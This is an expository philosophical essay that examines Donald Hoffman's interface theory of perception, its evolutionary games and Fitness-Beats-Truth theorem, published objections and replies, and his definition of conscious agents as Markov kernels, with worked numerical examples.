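Suppose first that its percepts are "low", for amounts below 50, and "high", for amounts above 50. These percepts are accurate but coarse. Low and high sites both have an average payoff of 0.5, so the creature does no better than if it chose at random, and it averages 0.5.

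Now suppose that its percepts are "middle", for amounts between 25 and 75, and "edges", for everything else. Middle sites have an average payoff of 0.75 and edge sites 0.25. The creature chooses a middle site whenever it can. Both sites are edges a quarter of the time, so it gets a middle site three times out of four, and its average payoff is

3/4 × 0.75 + 1/4 × 0.25 = 0.625.

This creature can't tell a drought from a flood, because both look like "edges" to it, but it still does 25% better than the creature that can.

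The comparison slightly understates how well accurate perception can do, because it puts the boundary between low and high at 50. If the boundary were at 25, the creature could at least avoid the driest sites, and its average payoff would be 0.5625. That is the highest average possible with two percepts that keep the amounts in order, so "middle" and "edges" still do better. But a creature that saw the exact amounts and knew the payoffs would average about 0.667, which is better than any of these. Accuracy is therefore a disadvantage here only when a creature has few percepts and has to use them for what matters most to its payoff.

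Justin Mark, who worked with Hoffman at Irvine, found that simulated evolution can arrive at the same solution. He adapted a program by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in which robots wander around a grid collecting soda cans. In his version, a square could hold up to ten cans. The payoff was highest for five cans and fell to zero for no cans or ten. The robots couldn't count the cans. They saw each square as red or green, and their genes determined which numbers of cans looked red. The genes were random at first, and the first robots foraged very badly. Hoffman and colleagues report that after 500 generations, all the skilled foragers saw squares with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans in one colour and squares with 2 to 8 cans in the other.

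The outcome depends on Mark's choice of a payoff that peaks at a middle amount. Hoffman and colleagues accept that accurate perception can succeed when the payoff rises or falls steadily with the amount. They expect such payoffs to be rare, because organisms have to keep many things, such as salt and temperature, within limits.

### The 2010 games

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) had earlier studied what happens when accurate perception uses up resources. In their simplest game, two players meet at three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. One player takes a territory, and the other then chooses from the remaining two. The food a player gets, minus the amount it uses to perceive, determines how common its strategy will be in the next generation.

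Truth players see the exact amount of food in every territory. Simple players see a territory as green if the amount is above a fixed boundary and as red if it isn't. They take a green territory if there is one, choosing at random if there are several.

Seeing more accurately puts truth players at a disadvantage in two ways. It takes more time, so a simple player always chooses first when it meets a truth player. It also takes more energy, because each bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) uses some. A simple player needs 3 bits to inspect the three territories, and a truth player needs about 20.

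Simple players drove truth players to extinction for most positions of the boundary. Truth players won only when the boundary was badly placed, near one end of the scale, and the payoff lost to gathering information was small.

Choosing first accounts for much of this result. Suppose the boundary is at 58, which is about the best place for a simple player choosing first. Mark and colleagues' formulas then give the following average amounts of food, before any deduction for information.

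| | Against a simple player | Against a truth player |
|---|---|---|
| Simple player gets | 59 | 70 |
| Truth player gets | 55 | 63 |

Simple players do better against both kinds of opponent, so they would take over even if gathering information carried no penalty. But if each player also had an equal chance of choosing first, truth players would take over. The game illustrates well why a hurried animal might settle for rough categories, but it gives no reason to think accurate perception is useless in itself.

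Mark and colleagues then added water, which simple players couldn't see. When the amounts of food and water were unrelated, truth players could survive against the best simple players only if perceiving used up less than about 7% of their expected payoff. Adding territories helped truth players up to about eight. Beyond that, they lost more by inspecting another territory than they gained from the extra choice.

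Fine distinctions also brought little benefit. In a game with three territories and two resources, Mark and colleagues tested players that divided the resource scale into equal steps. These players gained nothing from having more than about ten boundaries, even when there was no penalty for using more information. When the researchers instead looked for the boundaries that gave players the greatest gain, most were near the top of the scale, where they help a player choose between good territories.

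The simple players' perceptions are partly true, because every green territory has more food than every red one. Mark and colleagues therefore classify the simple strategy as a form of critical realism, the view that perception captures part of reality, and it is not yet an example of Hoffman's theory. So they also ran games in which the payoff peaked at a middling amount. Some players had categories that kept the amounts in order, while others had categories that followed the payoffs, as in the two-percept example. Players whose categories followed the payoffs could outcompete the others, even when truth players joined the game. These games bear more directly on the interface theory, because players with a coarse but accurate view lost to players with an inaccurate one.

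### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Simulations show only what happens in the cases simulated. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues set out to prove a general result in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They imagine a world with many possible states, each with a probability and a payoff, and a creature with a limited number of percepts. Since several states can produce the same percept, the creature can't be sure which state the world is in.

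Two strategies compete. Both have the same senses, and both know the probabilities and the payoffs. They differ in how they decide what a percept is worth:

- The Truth strategy uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to find the single most probable world state given the percept. The value of the percept is the payoff of that state.
- The Fitness strategy works out how probable every world state is given the percept. The value of the percept is the average of all their payoffs, weighted by those probabilities.

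Each strategy then chooses the option whose percept has the highest value. A Truth player in this theorem therefore makes its best guess about the world and acts as if the guess were certain, whereas a truth player in the 2010 games saw everything exactly.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods, one excellent but rare and two ordinary and common. A creature has two possible sensations, A and B, and each makes some foods more likely than others.

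| Food | Payoff | Probability given A | Probability given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

A Truth player reasons that A probably means the food worth 4 and B probably means the food worth 3, so it chooses A. A Fitness player calculates the averages:

- For A: 1/13 × 20 + 9/13 × 4 + 3/13 × 3 = 5.
- For B: 1/5 × 20 + 1/5 × 4 + 3/5 × 3 = 6.6.

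It chooses B. The Truth player loses because it considers only the most likely outcome and ignores the one-in-five chance of excellent food.

With the same percepts, no strategy can have a higher average payoff than the Fitness strategy, which by definition chooses the percept with the highest average. The theorem adds an estimate of how often it will be strictly better. If *n* is the number of percepts, then over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness strictly dominates Truth is at least

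(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1).

A strategy that strictly dominates will eventually take over the population, however few players start with it. The probability that the fitness strategy strictly dominates the truth strategy has a lower bound of 0 for three percepts, 1/2 for five, 0.8 for eleven and 0.98 for 101, and the bound approaches 1 as the number of percepts grows. The result also applies to large finite populations and to payoffs that change over time, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment.

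A Fitness player averages payoffs over the world states that could have produced its percept. The theorem then averages over the whole range of worlds, with every possible assignment of payoffs and probabilities.

Prakash and colleagues derive the bound by noting that Fitness can fail to dominate only if both strategies rank the same percept highest. They assume that all pairings of top-ranked percepts are equally likely, put the chance of a match at 2/(*n* − 1), and subtract it from 1. The assumption is reasonable if each percept covers a great many world states with unrelated payoffs. If each percept corresponded to exactly one world state, there would be nothing to average, and the two strategies would always agree. So the theorem applies best to worlds that are far richer than the creature's senses and have very irregular payoffs. Critics also doubt that the Truth strategy is a fair model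 of accurate perception.

### Payoffs and the structure of the world

Because Truth and Fitness players have the same senses, the theorem compares two ways of using a percept and doesn't settle whether the percepts themselves match the structure of the world. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* addresses that question with separate theorems, which concern only payoffs and assume nothing about how a creature perceives or reasons.

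The central idea is a homomorphism, which is a mapping from one set of things to another that preserves some structure, such as order. The mapping from a sound wave's amplitude to its loudness is an example. Within the range of human hearing, a wave with a greater amplitude sounds louder, so the mapping preserves order. It doesn't preserve proportions, because at 3,000 hertz, doubling the amplitude makes a tone sound only about 1.6 times as loud. In the two-percept example, "low" and "high" also preserve order, but "middle" and "edges" do not, because "edges" includes amounts both below and above those in "middle".

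Prakash and colleagues ask whether payoff functions are homomorphisms, meaning that they preserve structure in the world, such as the order of amounts from less to more. If the payoff rises steadily with the amount of a resource, percepts that track the payoff preserve this order, and selection can favour veridical perception. If the payoff rises and then falls, percepts that track it do not preserve the order.

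Prakash and colleagues work out how common each kind is by counting. If there are *n* world states and *m* possible payoffs, there are *m*^*n* ways to assign payoffs to states. They exclude the assignments in which no state has the highest payoff, which they consider implausible, leaving *m*^*n* − (*m* − 1)^*n*. Then they count how many of these preserve order, meaning the payoff never changes direction as the amount increases. About 7% do with five states and five payoffs, and about one in 67,000 with ten of each. The proportion approaches zero as the number of states grows.

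They prove similar results for three other structures:

- Permutation groups describe the ways of rearranging a set of objects, and mathematicians use them to define symmetry.
- Cyclic groups describe movements that eventually return to their starting point, such as turns of a clock hand. Moving a hand on by three hours and then by four is the same as moving it by seven, and moving it by twelve brings it back. With twelve states and twelve payoffs, at most 12 of about 5.8 trillion assignments preserve this structure, though it isn't obvious why anyone would expect payoffs to go round in a circle.
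- Measurable spaces specify which combinations of outcomes count as events that can have a probability, such as getting at least one head when tossing two coins. Apart from some special cases, payoffs almost never preserve this structure either.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that natural selection almost surely makes perceptions of order, symmetry, rotation and probability non-veridical. Their conclusion depends on giving every assignment of payoffs equal weight, including those in which the payoff changes erratically from one amount of a resource to the next. They defend equal weighting as the only unbiased choice and say that anyone who prefers another weighting must derive it from the logic of natural selection. Much of the dispute about the argument concerns equal weighting.

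Their own example of loudness seems to count against them, because human hearing evidently keeps amplitudes in order. They answer that people measure amplitude with instruments and describe it in human concepts. The match is then between two kinds of human observation and doesn't show that either matches the world. This reply is consistent, but it means that no experiment of this sort could show a perception to be veridical. The case against veridical perception therefore has to rest on the theorems and their assumptions.

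### What lies behind the interface

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't show what the world is made of. In the games and theorems, the world is a list of states, each with a probability and a payoff. The creature with two percepts, "middle" and "edges", would average 0.625 whether the amounts from 0 to 100 were litres of water, strengths of an unknown field or moods of a universal mind.

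Hoffman accepts this, and wrote in 2009 that the interface theory is compatible with idealism but "is not idealism", because it leaves the nature of objective reality open. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash also deny that they are arguing for idealism, by which they mean Berkeley's version. In the handbook chapter, Hoffman cites another theorem that further widens the gap between the interface theory and idealism. According to this theorem, creatures could perceive three-dimensional space and act in it with complete success, even landing a spacecraft on Mars, in a world that had no such structure. They could infer from their success only that the world has at least a certain number of states.

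A physicalist who accepted all this would have to stop treating space, time and particles as fundamental, but could still believe that something non-mental lies behind the icons and gives rise to experience. Some physicists already think that space and time derive from something deeper, and this doesn't imply that the deeper thing is a mind.

Hoffman and Prakash therefore need a further step to reach idealism. They argue that if neurons are only icons, they have no causal powers and can't produce experience, so a theory of consciousness has to start from something other than neurons. They want a theory with only one fundamental kind of thing, and they propose that the world consists entirely of conscious agents.

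The argument about neurons doesn't establish its conclusion. The circuits behind an icon on a screen can delete a file even though the icon can't. Likewise, whatever lies behind the appearance of a neuron might produce experience, and the evolutionary argument gives no reason to think that it is mental. Hoffman and Prakash offer their proposal as a hypothesis to develop and test, and say it "might be precisely wrong".

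## Does evolution hide the truth? Objections and replies

Hoffman's games and theorems could support a modest conclusion or a strong one. The modest conclusion is that perception is selective and differs between species, so a bat and a monkey in the same tree perceive very different things. Almost all vision scientists would agree. The strong conclusion is that nothing people perceive, including space, time and physical objects, matches the structure of reality. Hoffman defends the strong conclusion, and only that one should worry a physicalist.

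Some objections miss Hoffman's claim. In Scientific American's *Did Humans Evolve to See Things as They Really Are?*, Michael Shermer notes that some harmless snakes have evolved to look like poisonous ones, and argues that mimicry works only if there is an objective reality to mimic. Allan (2022) criticizes Hoffman in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism* but answers this objection for him. The harmless snake copies how the poisonous snake looks to a predator, much as a player in a virtual-reality game can copy another player's avatar. This answer works because, although something real must make one snake deadly and the other harmless, as Hoffman agrees, it needn't have the stripes that a predator sees.

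Shermer also asks why anyone should have to choose between fitness and truth. That is a better question, and several of the stronger objections build on it.

### Peaked payoffs and rigid rules

Hoffman accepts that his games depend on payoffs that peak at a middling amount. Allan thinks they also depend on how Hoffman set up the players. In one game, every player saw amounts from 0 to 100 in four colours. Because four is an even number, the accurate player had a colour boundary exactly at the peak, which split the best amounts between two colours. Allan argues that with three or five colours the accurate player would have done as well as its rival.

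Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, rebuilt the game and calculated the scores. A creature chooses among three resources, each with a value between 0 and 1 that it sees as one of four colours. The payoff is highest at 0.5 and close to zero at both ends. Martínez compares this to bananas that go from green to yellow to black. The creature must always take the resource with the highest-ranking colour. If its colours keep the values in order, its top colour has to include black bananas as well as yellow ones, and it averages 0.48 at best. A creature whose colours follow the payoffs averages 0.67.

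But a real animal doesn't have to prefer the highest value on a scale. If the accurate creature divided the values into low, middle and high, with the middle running from about 0.31 to 0.69, and preferred the middle, it would average about 0.63. The interface creature would still win, so Allan overstates the point, but most of the gap comes from the rule for choosing, not from accurate perception.

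Percepts that follow payoffs also have a drawback, which Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* traces to an objection published in 2015. If an animal perceives only how good or bad its salt level is, it can tell that something is wrong, but not whether it needs more salt or less. The creature that sees "middle" and "edges" has the same problem with water.

Hoffman and his co-authors replied that the animal can try something and notice whether things improve. They also mentioned megapodes, birds that look after themselves from the day they hatch. The reply shows that an animal could in principle regulate itself without perceiving amounts in order. But trial and error is a poor method when one error can kill, and the megapodes seem to support the critics' case. If a chick needs to warm up when cold and cool down when hot, and hasn't had time to learn how, it needs different percepts for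 hot and cold.

Another reply uses Hoffman's own terms, in which payoffs depend partly on the action. As salt in the body rises, the payoff of eating salt falls and the payoff of drinking fresh water rises. An animal that tracked both payoffs would know which way to correct the imbalance, and would also track the body's salt levels in the right order.

Martínez makes a related point about animals that combine information from two senses. Some bark beetles choose a tree by its smell, but the right choice also depends on the colour of the bark. In his model, dark and light trees are equally common, and the payoff peaks at a smell value of 0.2 for dark trees and 0.8 for light ones. An interface strategy that follows only one peak gets an average payoff of about 0.40, and one that follows both gets 0.44. A beetle whose percepts keep the smells in order averages 0.66 by choosing the lowest smell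 value when the bark is dark and the highest when it is light. This advantage appears once the peaks are more than about 0.15 apart.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the accurate beetle changes its rule with the bark. The interface beetles always prefer the same colour, even though they could see the bark too. This must account for some of the difference between 0.44 and 0.66. In a fair contest, every creature would know its current goal and could use its percepts however suits that goal.

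### Many goals and one way of seeing

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues ran such a contest in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). They start with a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty water but finds its best food in fresh water. If very salty and fresh pools looked the same to the frog, it could find a place for its eggs but would often look for food in the wrong pool. If it could only tell fresh water from all other water, it would eat well but lose its eggs in pools that were too salty.

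The two-percept example from the previous section illustrates this numerically. The creature chose between two sites with random amounts of water from 0 to 100, and the payoff peaked at 50. Suppose it sometimes has a second goal, for which the payoff rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the amount of water increases. The creature always knows which goal it has, and it picks the site whose percept indicates the higher expected payoff.

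| What the creature perceives | Peaked payoff | Rising payoff | Average if both goals are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.563 |
| Middle or edges | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| Which quarter of the scale | 0.625 | 0.656 | 0.641 |
| Four percepts tuned to the peaked payoff | 0.656 | 0.5 | 0.578 |

The percepts "middle" and "edges" are useless for the rising payoff, because both kinds of site contain 50 units on average. With two percepts, neither creature has an overall advantage. With four, the creature that perceives the quarters in order does slightly worse on the peaked payoff but gains much more on the rising one.

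Berke and colleagues used the kind of evolutionary simulation Hoffman's group had introduced. A resource came in 11 amounts, and each of 1,000 creatures inherited a fixed rule for which amounts looked red and which looked green. In each of 100 rounds, a creature saw between 2 and 11 options, worked out which colour had the higher average payoff for its current goal, and took an option of that colour. Creatures with higher total payoffs had more offspring, and each amount had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing colour in the next generation.

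The researchers used Hoffman's definition, counting perception as veridical if all the red amounts were larger than all the green ones, or all smaller. Only about 1% of the possible rules meet this definition, and the creatures started with random rules. The researchers left out payoffs that only rise or only fall, because those automatically favour veridical perception.

They tested nine different numbers of payoff functions, running 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each. With only one payoff function, the most common rule at the end was veridical in 8% of simulations, which agrees with Hoffman's results. That share rose to 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 payoff functions, most of the creatures split the scale almost evenly, with five amounts in one colour and six in the other.

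These payoff functions were random and often similar, so the result doesn't show that an animal would need hundreds of goals before accurate perception became an advantage. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used two payoff functions and varied how much they overlapped. Veridical perception won in about 10% of simulations when the functions were almost identical, in 91% when they overlapped by about 50%, and in all of them when they overlapped by about 10%. Tarozzi and four colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They argue that Hoffman's models neglect changes in the environment, and in their own models selection favours a partly realistic representation.

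Hoffman had already considered whether having more goals should make perception more veridical. Berke and colleagues quote a 2012 paper in which he and Manish Singh saw "no principled reason why" it should, but left the question open until someone built detailed models.

In *Fusions of Consciousness* (2023), Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner respond to the simulations. They reject the assumption that a creature must always turn the same stimulus into the same percept. For example, someone stroking a kitten has visual and tactile percepts of it at the same time, and can attend to either. They say the senses sort countless payoffs into tens of thousands of convenient units, which people call objects. On this account, a creature with many goals needs many icons, but none of them has to be accurate.

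They are right that one stimulus can produce several percepts, but it is doubtful that this saves the strong conclusion. Suppose the water creature has one sense that distinguishes "low" from "high" amounts and another that distinguishes "middle" from "edges". Together they identify which quarter of the scale an amount is in. "Low" with "edges" means 0 to 25, "low" with "middle" means 25 to 50, and so on. Adding a percept for a different goal has given the creature more information about the world.

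Berke and colleagues accept that an interface could evolve if there were more dimensions of perception than tasks, because each dimension could then specialise. But people use sight for many purposes. A branch can be firewood, a weapon or a walking stick, and it doesn't look completely different whenever someone changes their mind about how to use it. Some psychologists think that goals alter perception, and Berke and colleagues present their argument as conditional on this point. Even so, goals would have to alter perception a great deal for each to have its own interface.

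Dalla Riva has since proved a more general result. If a creature has one fixed way of perceiving for many tasks, selection favours percepts that distinguish exactly the states of the world that some task requires it to tell apart. The creature loses nothing if other states look the same. Dalla Riva calls this ecological veridicality and concludes that Hoffman and Berke are each partly right, because selection doesn't favour the whole truth but does favour the distinctions that matter to a species, up to the number of percepts it has.

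A population may never reach the best way of perceiving if the necessary mutations aren't available. In Dalla Riva's simulations with 11 states and 11 percepts, about 65% of the population came to distinguish every state when the tasks were varied enough, but almost none did when the tasks hardly separated some of the states. The theorem also requires only that a creature can tell states apart. A creature with a different sensation for every amount of water would satisfy it even if the order of the sensations didn't match the order of the amounts. Hoffman could therefore accept the theorem and say that it describes a very detailed interface.

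Berke's simulations have a similar limit. The 11 amounts have an order from the start, and the payoffs vary smoothly along it. The simulations show that varied goals can make perception preserve an order that payoffs follow, but not that the order people perceive as distance, for example, exists in the world. They still undermine Hoffman's main reason for denying that it exists, which was that selection would drive out any creature that perceived such an order.

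### Averaging over all possible payoffs

Hoffman's group also relies on the counting theorems, according to which almost no way of assigning payoffs preserves the world's structure. The obvious objection is that payoffs in nature aren't drawn at random from all possible payoffs. Martínez quotes O'Connor, who considers it "unwarranted" to assume that the structure of payoffs has little to do with the structure of the world.

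In most of the assignments that the theorems count, neighbouring states have unrelated payoffs. Forty litres of water might save an animal's life, 41 might kill it and 42 might make no difference. An animal in such a world could learn nothing about 41 litres from its experience with 40. In the real world, neighbouring states usually have similar payoffs. A slightly saltier pool, for example, is usually about as good for the frog's eggs.

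Hoffman's collaborators challenged critics of equal weighting to derive an alternative from the logic of natural selection, and Berke and colleagues come close to doing so. If payoffs were unrelated to a dimension such as saltiness, perceiving saltiness would bring no benefit and there would be no reason for a sense of it to evolve. Berke and colleagues expect that if payoffs in their simulations were very irregular, selection would favour neither accurate nor interface percepts. The senses that exist should therefore be the ones for which similar things have similar payoffs.

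A defender of Hoffman could say that this begs the question, because people know about saltiness through perception. That is fair, but equal weighting is also an assumption about the world, namely that payoffs have regularities only by coincidence. Anyone who assumed the same about the future would have no reason to expect the sun to rise tomorrow, since almost all possible futures are irregular.

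This objection is strong against the counting theorems but weaker against the games. A payoff that rises smoothly to a peak and then falls is regular, yet a creature with few percepts and only that one goal still does best by perceiving only "middle" and "edges". Regular payoffs favour accurate perception when the creature has a variety of goals. A creature facing both the peaked and the rising payoff benefits from perceiving the amounts in order, but order would be no use to it if both payoffs were random.

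The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem is also open to objection because its Truth strategy ignores every state of the world except the most probable one. A person who thinks a mushroom is probably edible can also believe, correctly, that there is a 10% chance it is poisonous, and leave it alone. The Fitness strategy needs this kind of accurate information about probabilities to calculate average fitness. Its victory over Truth therefore shows that acting on a single best guess is unwise, and most people who believe in veridical perception would agree.

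### Does the argument refute itself?

Hoffman uses facts about organisms, genes and food to argue that all three are icons. Allan quotes him as accepting that DNA does not exist when nobody perceives it, which would make it hard to see what evolved.

Allan puts the problem as three statements that he thinks can't all be true:

1. Perception supports the claim that perception evolved by natural selection.
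2. Perception did evolve by natural selection.
3. Natural selection generally drives true perceptions to extinction.

The three statements aren't strictly inconsistent. A perception can be evidence for something without resembling it, as a fuel gauge shows how much petrol is left although its needle doesn't look like petrol. But the gauge is evidence only because the needle is connected to the tank in a known, regular way. Hoffman needs to explain how fossils, as people perceive them, are connected to whatever happened before there were people.

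Allan also poses a dilemma. If the observations behind the theory are veridical, the theory is false, and if they aren't, the theory is false because its premises are false. The second half goes too far, since a conclusion drawn from false premises may still be true. But the theory would then lack support, which is a serious problem for a scientific theory.

Hoffman has given several replies. In 2014 he and Prakash said they were only drawing out what follows if perception evolved by natural selection, and that a hypothesis can have surprising consequences without being contradictory. Allan answers that this doesn't address how perception could support the hypothesis. Hummel similarly complained that if the interface theory is true, nobody can ever know it. The reply in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* is that nobody can prove any scientific theory,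 because many theories always fit the same data. This is true, but Hummel's complaint would still stand if one asked only for good evidence rather than proof.

The most substantial reply is that the argument applies to the senses, not to reasoning. Hoffman and colleagues say that each mental capacity needs its own study, and that selection favours some skill in logic and mathematics. Two bites of a pear have a higher payoff than one, so an animal benefits from reasoning correctly about payoffs even if the pear is only an icon. Hoffman and colleagues can then trust the mathematics of the theorems without trusting their senses.

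This answers the charge that the argument undermines its own logic, but it doesn't explain how anyone knows that the mathematics applies to the world. As Allan says, being able to add two and two doesn't help in counting apples if the apples are really oranges. A theorem about payoffs and populations applies to human perception only if there are, or were, populations whose members competed for payoffs, and biologists learned about those through their senses.

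The pear example has a further problem. Two bites are better than one only while the animal is hungry, and after enough pears another bite will make it ill. The payoff rises and then falls, which is the pattern Hoffman uses to argue against accurate perception of amounts. If he counted all the ways payoffs could depend on the number of bites, and weighted them equally, he would find that almost none favour a creature that keeps numbers in order. He sensibly doesn't do this for arithmetic. But if regular payoffs and a variety of uses can make arithmetic reliable, they might do the same for the perception of size or distance, and he hasn't explained why they wouldn't.

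Hoffman has also appealed to the idea that natural selection will operate on anything that makes varied copies of itself, whether or not it consists of DNA. He calls this the algorithmic core of evolution, and others call it Universal Darwinism. The theorems require only this abstract process. Hoffman says that once they have shown that organisms and DNA are icons, one can discard the assumptions that led to that conclusion. Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, argues that Hoffman's reasoning is self-defeating and that the appeal to Universal Darwinism leads to a fatal dilemma.

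This argument could face a dilemma. If copying and selection really occur behind the interface, then people have discovered something important about reality by studying finches and fossils, so their perceptions must have preserved at least that much of its structure. If copying and selection occur only among the icons, they can't have shaped the relation between the icons and reality, and we can learn nothing about that relation from the theorems.

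Hoffman's best option is to treat the argument as a *reductio*, which assumes an opponent's view to show that it leads to a contradiction. Physicalists believe in evolution and usually also believe that perception is veridical. If evolution implied that perception is not veridical, they would have to give up one of these beliefs, whatever Hoffman believes about DNA. Such an argument doesn't refute itself, but it can't establish the strong conclusion either, because someone who accepted it might reject evolution or not know what to believe. It also works only if evolution does imply that perception is not veridical, and the simulations with many goals give physicalists good reason to deny this.

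### Other minds

Hoffman replaces physical objects with conscious agents, so he still believes in minds other than his own. The philosopher Philip Goff objects that people's judgments about other minds evolved too. Natural selection shaped the tendency to see pain in a face just as it shaped the tendency to see a table in a room. If an evolved origin is a reason to distrust the belief in the table, it seems an equally good reason to distrust the belief that anyone else is in pain.

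Hoffman could repeat that each capacity needs its own study, and suggest that a social animal benefits from being right about other minds. But other animals affect it through their behaviour. An animal that expects a rival's attack benefits equally whether the rival feels anger or nothing. Selection for predicting behaviour would therefore favour a belief in other minds whenever the belief was useful, even if it was false.

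People who trust their senses can argue by analogy that other people probably have experiences as they do, because other people have similar bodies and brains and behave in similar ways. This argument has well-known weaknesses, since it generalises from one case, but Hoffman would have trouble using it at all. He thinks bodies and brains are icons, and his theory implies that things with the same icon may be very different. The creature that sees only "edges", for example, has the same icon for a drought and a flood.

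Hoffman has a better answer. He can give up any claim that evolution made people good judges of other minds. He knows his own experience at first hand, and he can propose, as a hypothesis to test by its results, that the rest of reality consists of conscious agents. That would meet Goff's objection, but a physicalist can propose matter as a hypothesis on the same terms.

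## Hoffman's conscious agents and the attempt to derive physics

Hoffman wants people to judge his hypothesis by whether it produces physics. He thinks a theory that starts from consciousness must explain everything physicalists can already explain, with the same precision, and then go further. He hopes to derive the equations of physics, whereas Kastrup sets himself the easier task of keeping the equations and changing only what they describe.

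### The Planck-scale argument

The evolutionary argument concerns the senses. Hoffman has a separate reason for looking beneath spacetime (space and time taken together, as in Einstein's theories), and it comes from physics. In *Fusions of Consciousness*, Hoffman and colleagues present it roughly as follows:

1. To see smaller things, one needs light or other radiation with a shorter wavelength.
2. Radiation with a shorter wavelength has more energy. The formula is *E* = *hc*/*λ*, where *λ* is the wavelength, *h* is Planck's constant and *c* is the speed of light.
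3. Energy is equivalent to mass, and mass curves spacetime.
4. Near the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres, the radiation packs so much energy into so small a space that a black hole forms and destroys the object under study.
5. Adding energy makes the black hole bigger, so the view gets worse.

A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. A black hole with energy *E* has a radius of 2*GE*/*c*^4, where *G* is the constant in Newton's law of gravity. If the energy is *hc*/*λ*, the radius is 2*Gh*/(*c*^3*λ*), which grows as the wavelength shrinks. The radius equals the wavelength at about 6 × 10^−35 metres, a few times the Planck length. No measurement of this kind can distinguish points much closer together than that, and a similar limit applies to times below about 10^−43 seconds.

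Hoffman and his co-authors also argue that a more precise measuring device needs more parts, which make it heavier, and that in a room of fixed size, a precise enough device would collapse into a black hole before it could measure anything.

Many physicists conclude that spacetime is not fundamental. Hoffman quotes Nima Arkani-Hamed, who said in a 2010 lecture that "spacetime is doomed", and Nathan Seiberg, who is "almost certain that space and time are illusions". They mean that spacetime arises from something deeper, and they are looking for it in strings, networks of loops or new kinds of geometry, none of which is a mind. Hoffman accepts that physics doesn't show what lies beneath spacetime, and he presents conscious agents as his own proposal.

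Hoffman also draws a stronger conclusion than the argument supports. Temperature isn't fundamental, because it arises from the motion of molecules, but a stove is hot whether or not anyone touches it. Spacetime might likewise be derivative and still exist when no one perceives it. Hoffman treats the argument as another reason to reject theories that start with neurons, but no physicalist thinks neurons are fundamental. A neuron's body is around 10^−5 metres across, about thirty powers of ten above the Planck length, and the ordinary physics of space and time works very well at that scale. The argument is a problem for people who think reality fundamentally consists of particles located in space, including some panpsychists. Other physicalists can leave the question of whether spacetime is fundamental to physicists.

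### The definition of a conscious agent

Hoffman starts with two assumptions: there are experiences, and there are probabilistic relations among them. The taste of chocolate, for example, may often lead to a feeling of elation. A conscious agent is his mathematical unit for describing such relations. It involves three sets:

- *X*, the experiences the agent can have
- *G*, the actions it can take
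- *W*, the states the world can be in

Three Markov kernels connect these sets. A Markov kernel is a table of probabilities for what comes next, given what is happening now, with each row adding up to 1. The decision kernel *D* gives the probability of each action for each experience. The action kernel *A* gives the probability of each state of the world for each action, and the perception kernel *P* gives the probability of each experience for each state of the world. Some versions add a counter that goes up by one whenever the agent completes the cycle.

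Hoffman's definition assumes only that probabilities can be assigned to experiences. It doesn't require *X* to include relations of similarity, such as red looking closer to orange than to green, because he doesn't want to assume that all experiences have degrees of similarity.

Suppose an agent can see only red or green and can either press a button or wait, in a world that is either calm or busy. Its kernels might be these:

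| Kernel | Given | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Red | Press 0.9, wait 0.1 |
| Decision | Green | Press 0.2, wait 0.8 |
| Action | Press | Calm 1, busy 0 |
| Action | Wait | Calm 0.5, busy 0.5 |
| Perception | Calm | Red 0.2, green 0.8 |
| Perception | Busy | Red 0.6, green 0.4 |

If the agent sees red now, it can see red again by three routes. It can press and find the world calm (0.9 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.18), wait and find it calm (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01), or wait and find it busy (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03). The total is 0.22. Doing this for every pair of experiences is the same as multiplying the three tables as matrices, *Q* = *DAP*. The product is the experience kernel, which Hoffman calls the qualia kernel:

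| | Red next | Green next |
|---|---|---|
| Red now | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Green now | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The experience kernel describes how one experience follows another and leaves out the decisions, the actions and the world. Many different agents share the same kernel. Hoffman's more recent work uses little besides this kernel. In the Trace Institute's *A research program for the foundations of reality*, an agent consists only of its possible experiences, the kernel *Q* and a counter. A note in the institute's 2026 draft *Whitepaper* explains that the earlier definition assumed one could always separate what happens inside an agent from what happens outside it, and that the new definition is more cautious.

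Hoffman takes an agent's experiences as given and uses matrices to describe the order in which they come. The numbers in the matrices would be the same if the agent saw blue wherever it now sees red. So the matrices don't explain any specific experience, and Hoffman rightly criticises physicalists for the same failure. Physicalists can't say, for instance, which brain activity must be the taste of chocolate and could not be the taste of vanilla.

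### Conscious realism

The definition would suit a simple robot in a physical world. It becomes idealist when Hoffman adds conscious realism, the thesis that the world *W* is a network of conscious agents, including the agent in question. Each agent's actions change the probabilities of other agents' experiences. *Conscious Agents and the Subatomic World*, a research proposal by Hoffman, Prakash and Chattopadhyay (2023), compares the network to Twitter, where each user reads some messages, decides what to write and sends it to followers. Agents can also combine into larger agents.

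This network isn't in space. Hoffman says agents are neither smaller nor larger than particles, because size belongs to the interface. He compares them to Leibniz's monads, simple substances that contain only perceptions and changes of perception.

Hoffman and his co-authors point out that a network of conscious agents can compute anything a computer can. They count this as a strength because it lets them build models of memory, attention or a self out of agents. But if agents can imitate any computable process, successfully imitating one is weak evidence that it consists of agents.

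### Markov chains and particle collisions

Goff doubts that the project is worth attempting. He says the equations of physics were hard enough to find, and he sees no reason to invent a deeper layer of mathematics that has to give exactly the same predictions. Hoffman answers that physicists have already found structures beneath spacetime, so he only has to connect agents to those.

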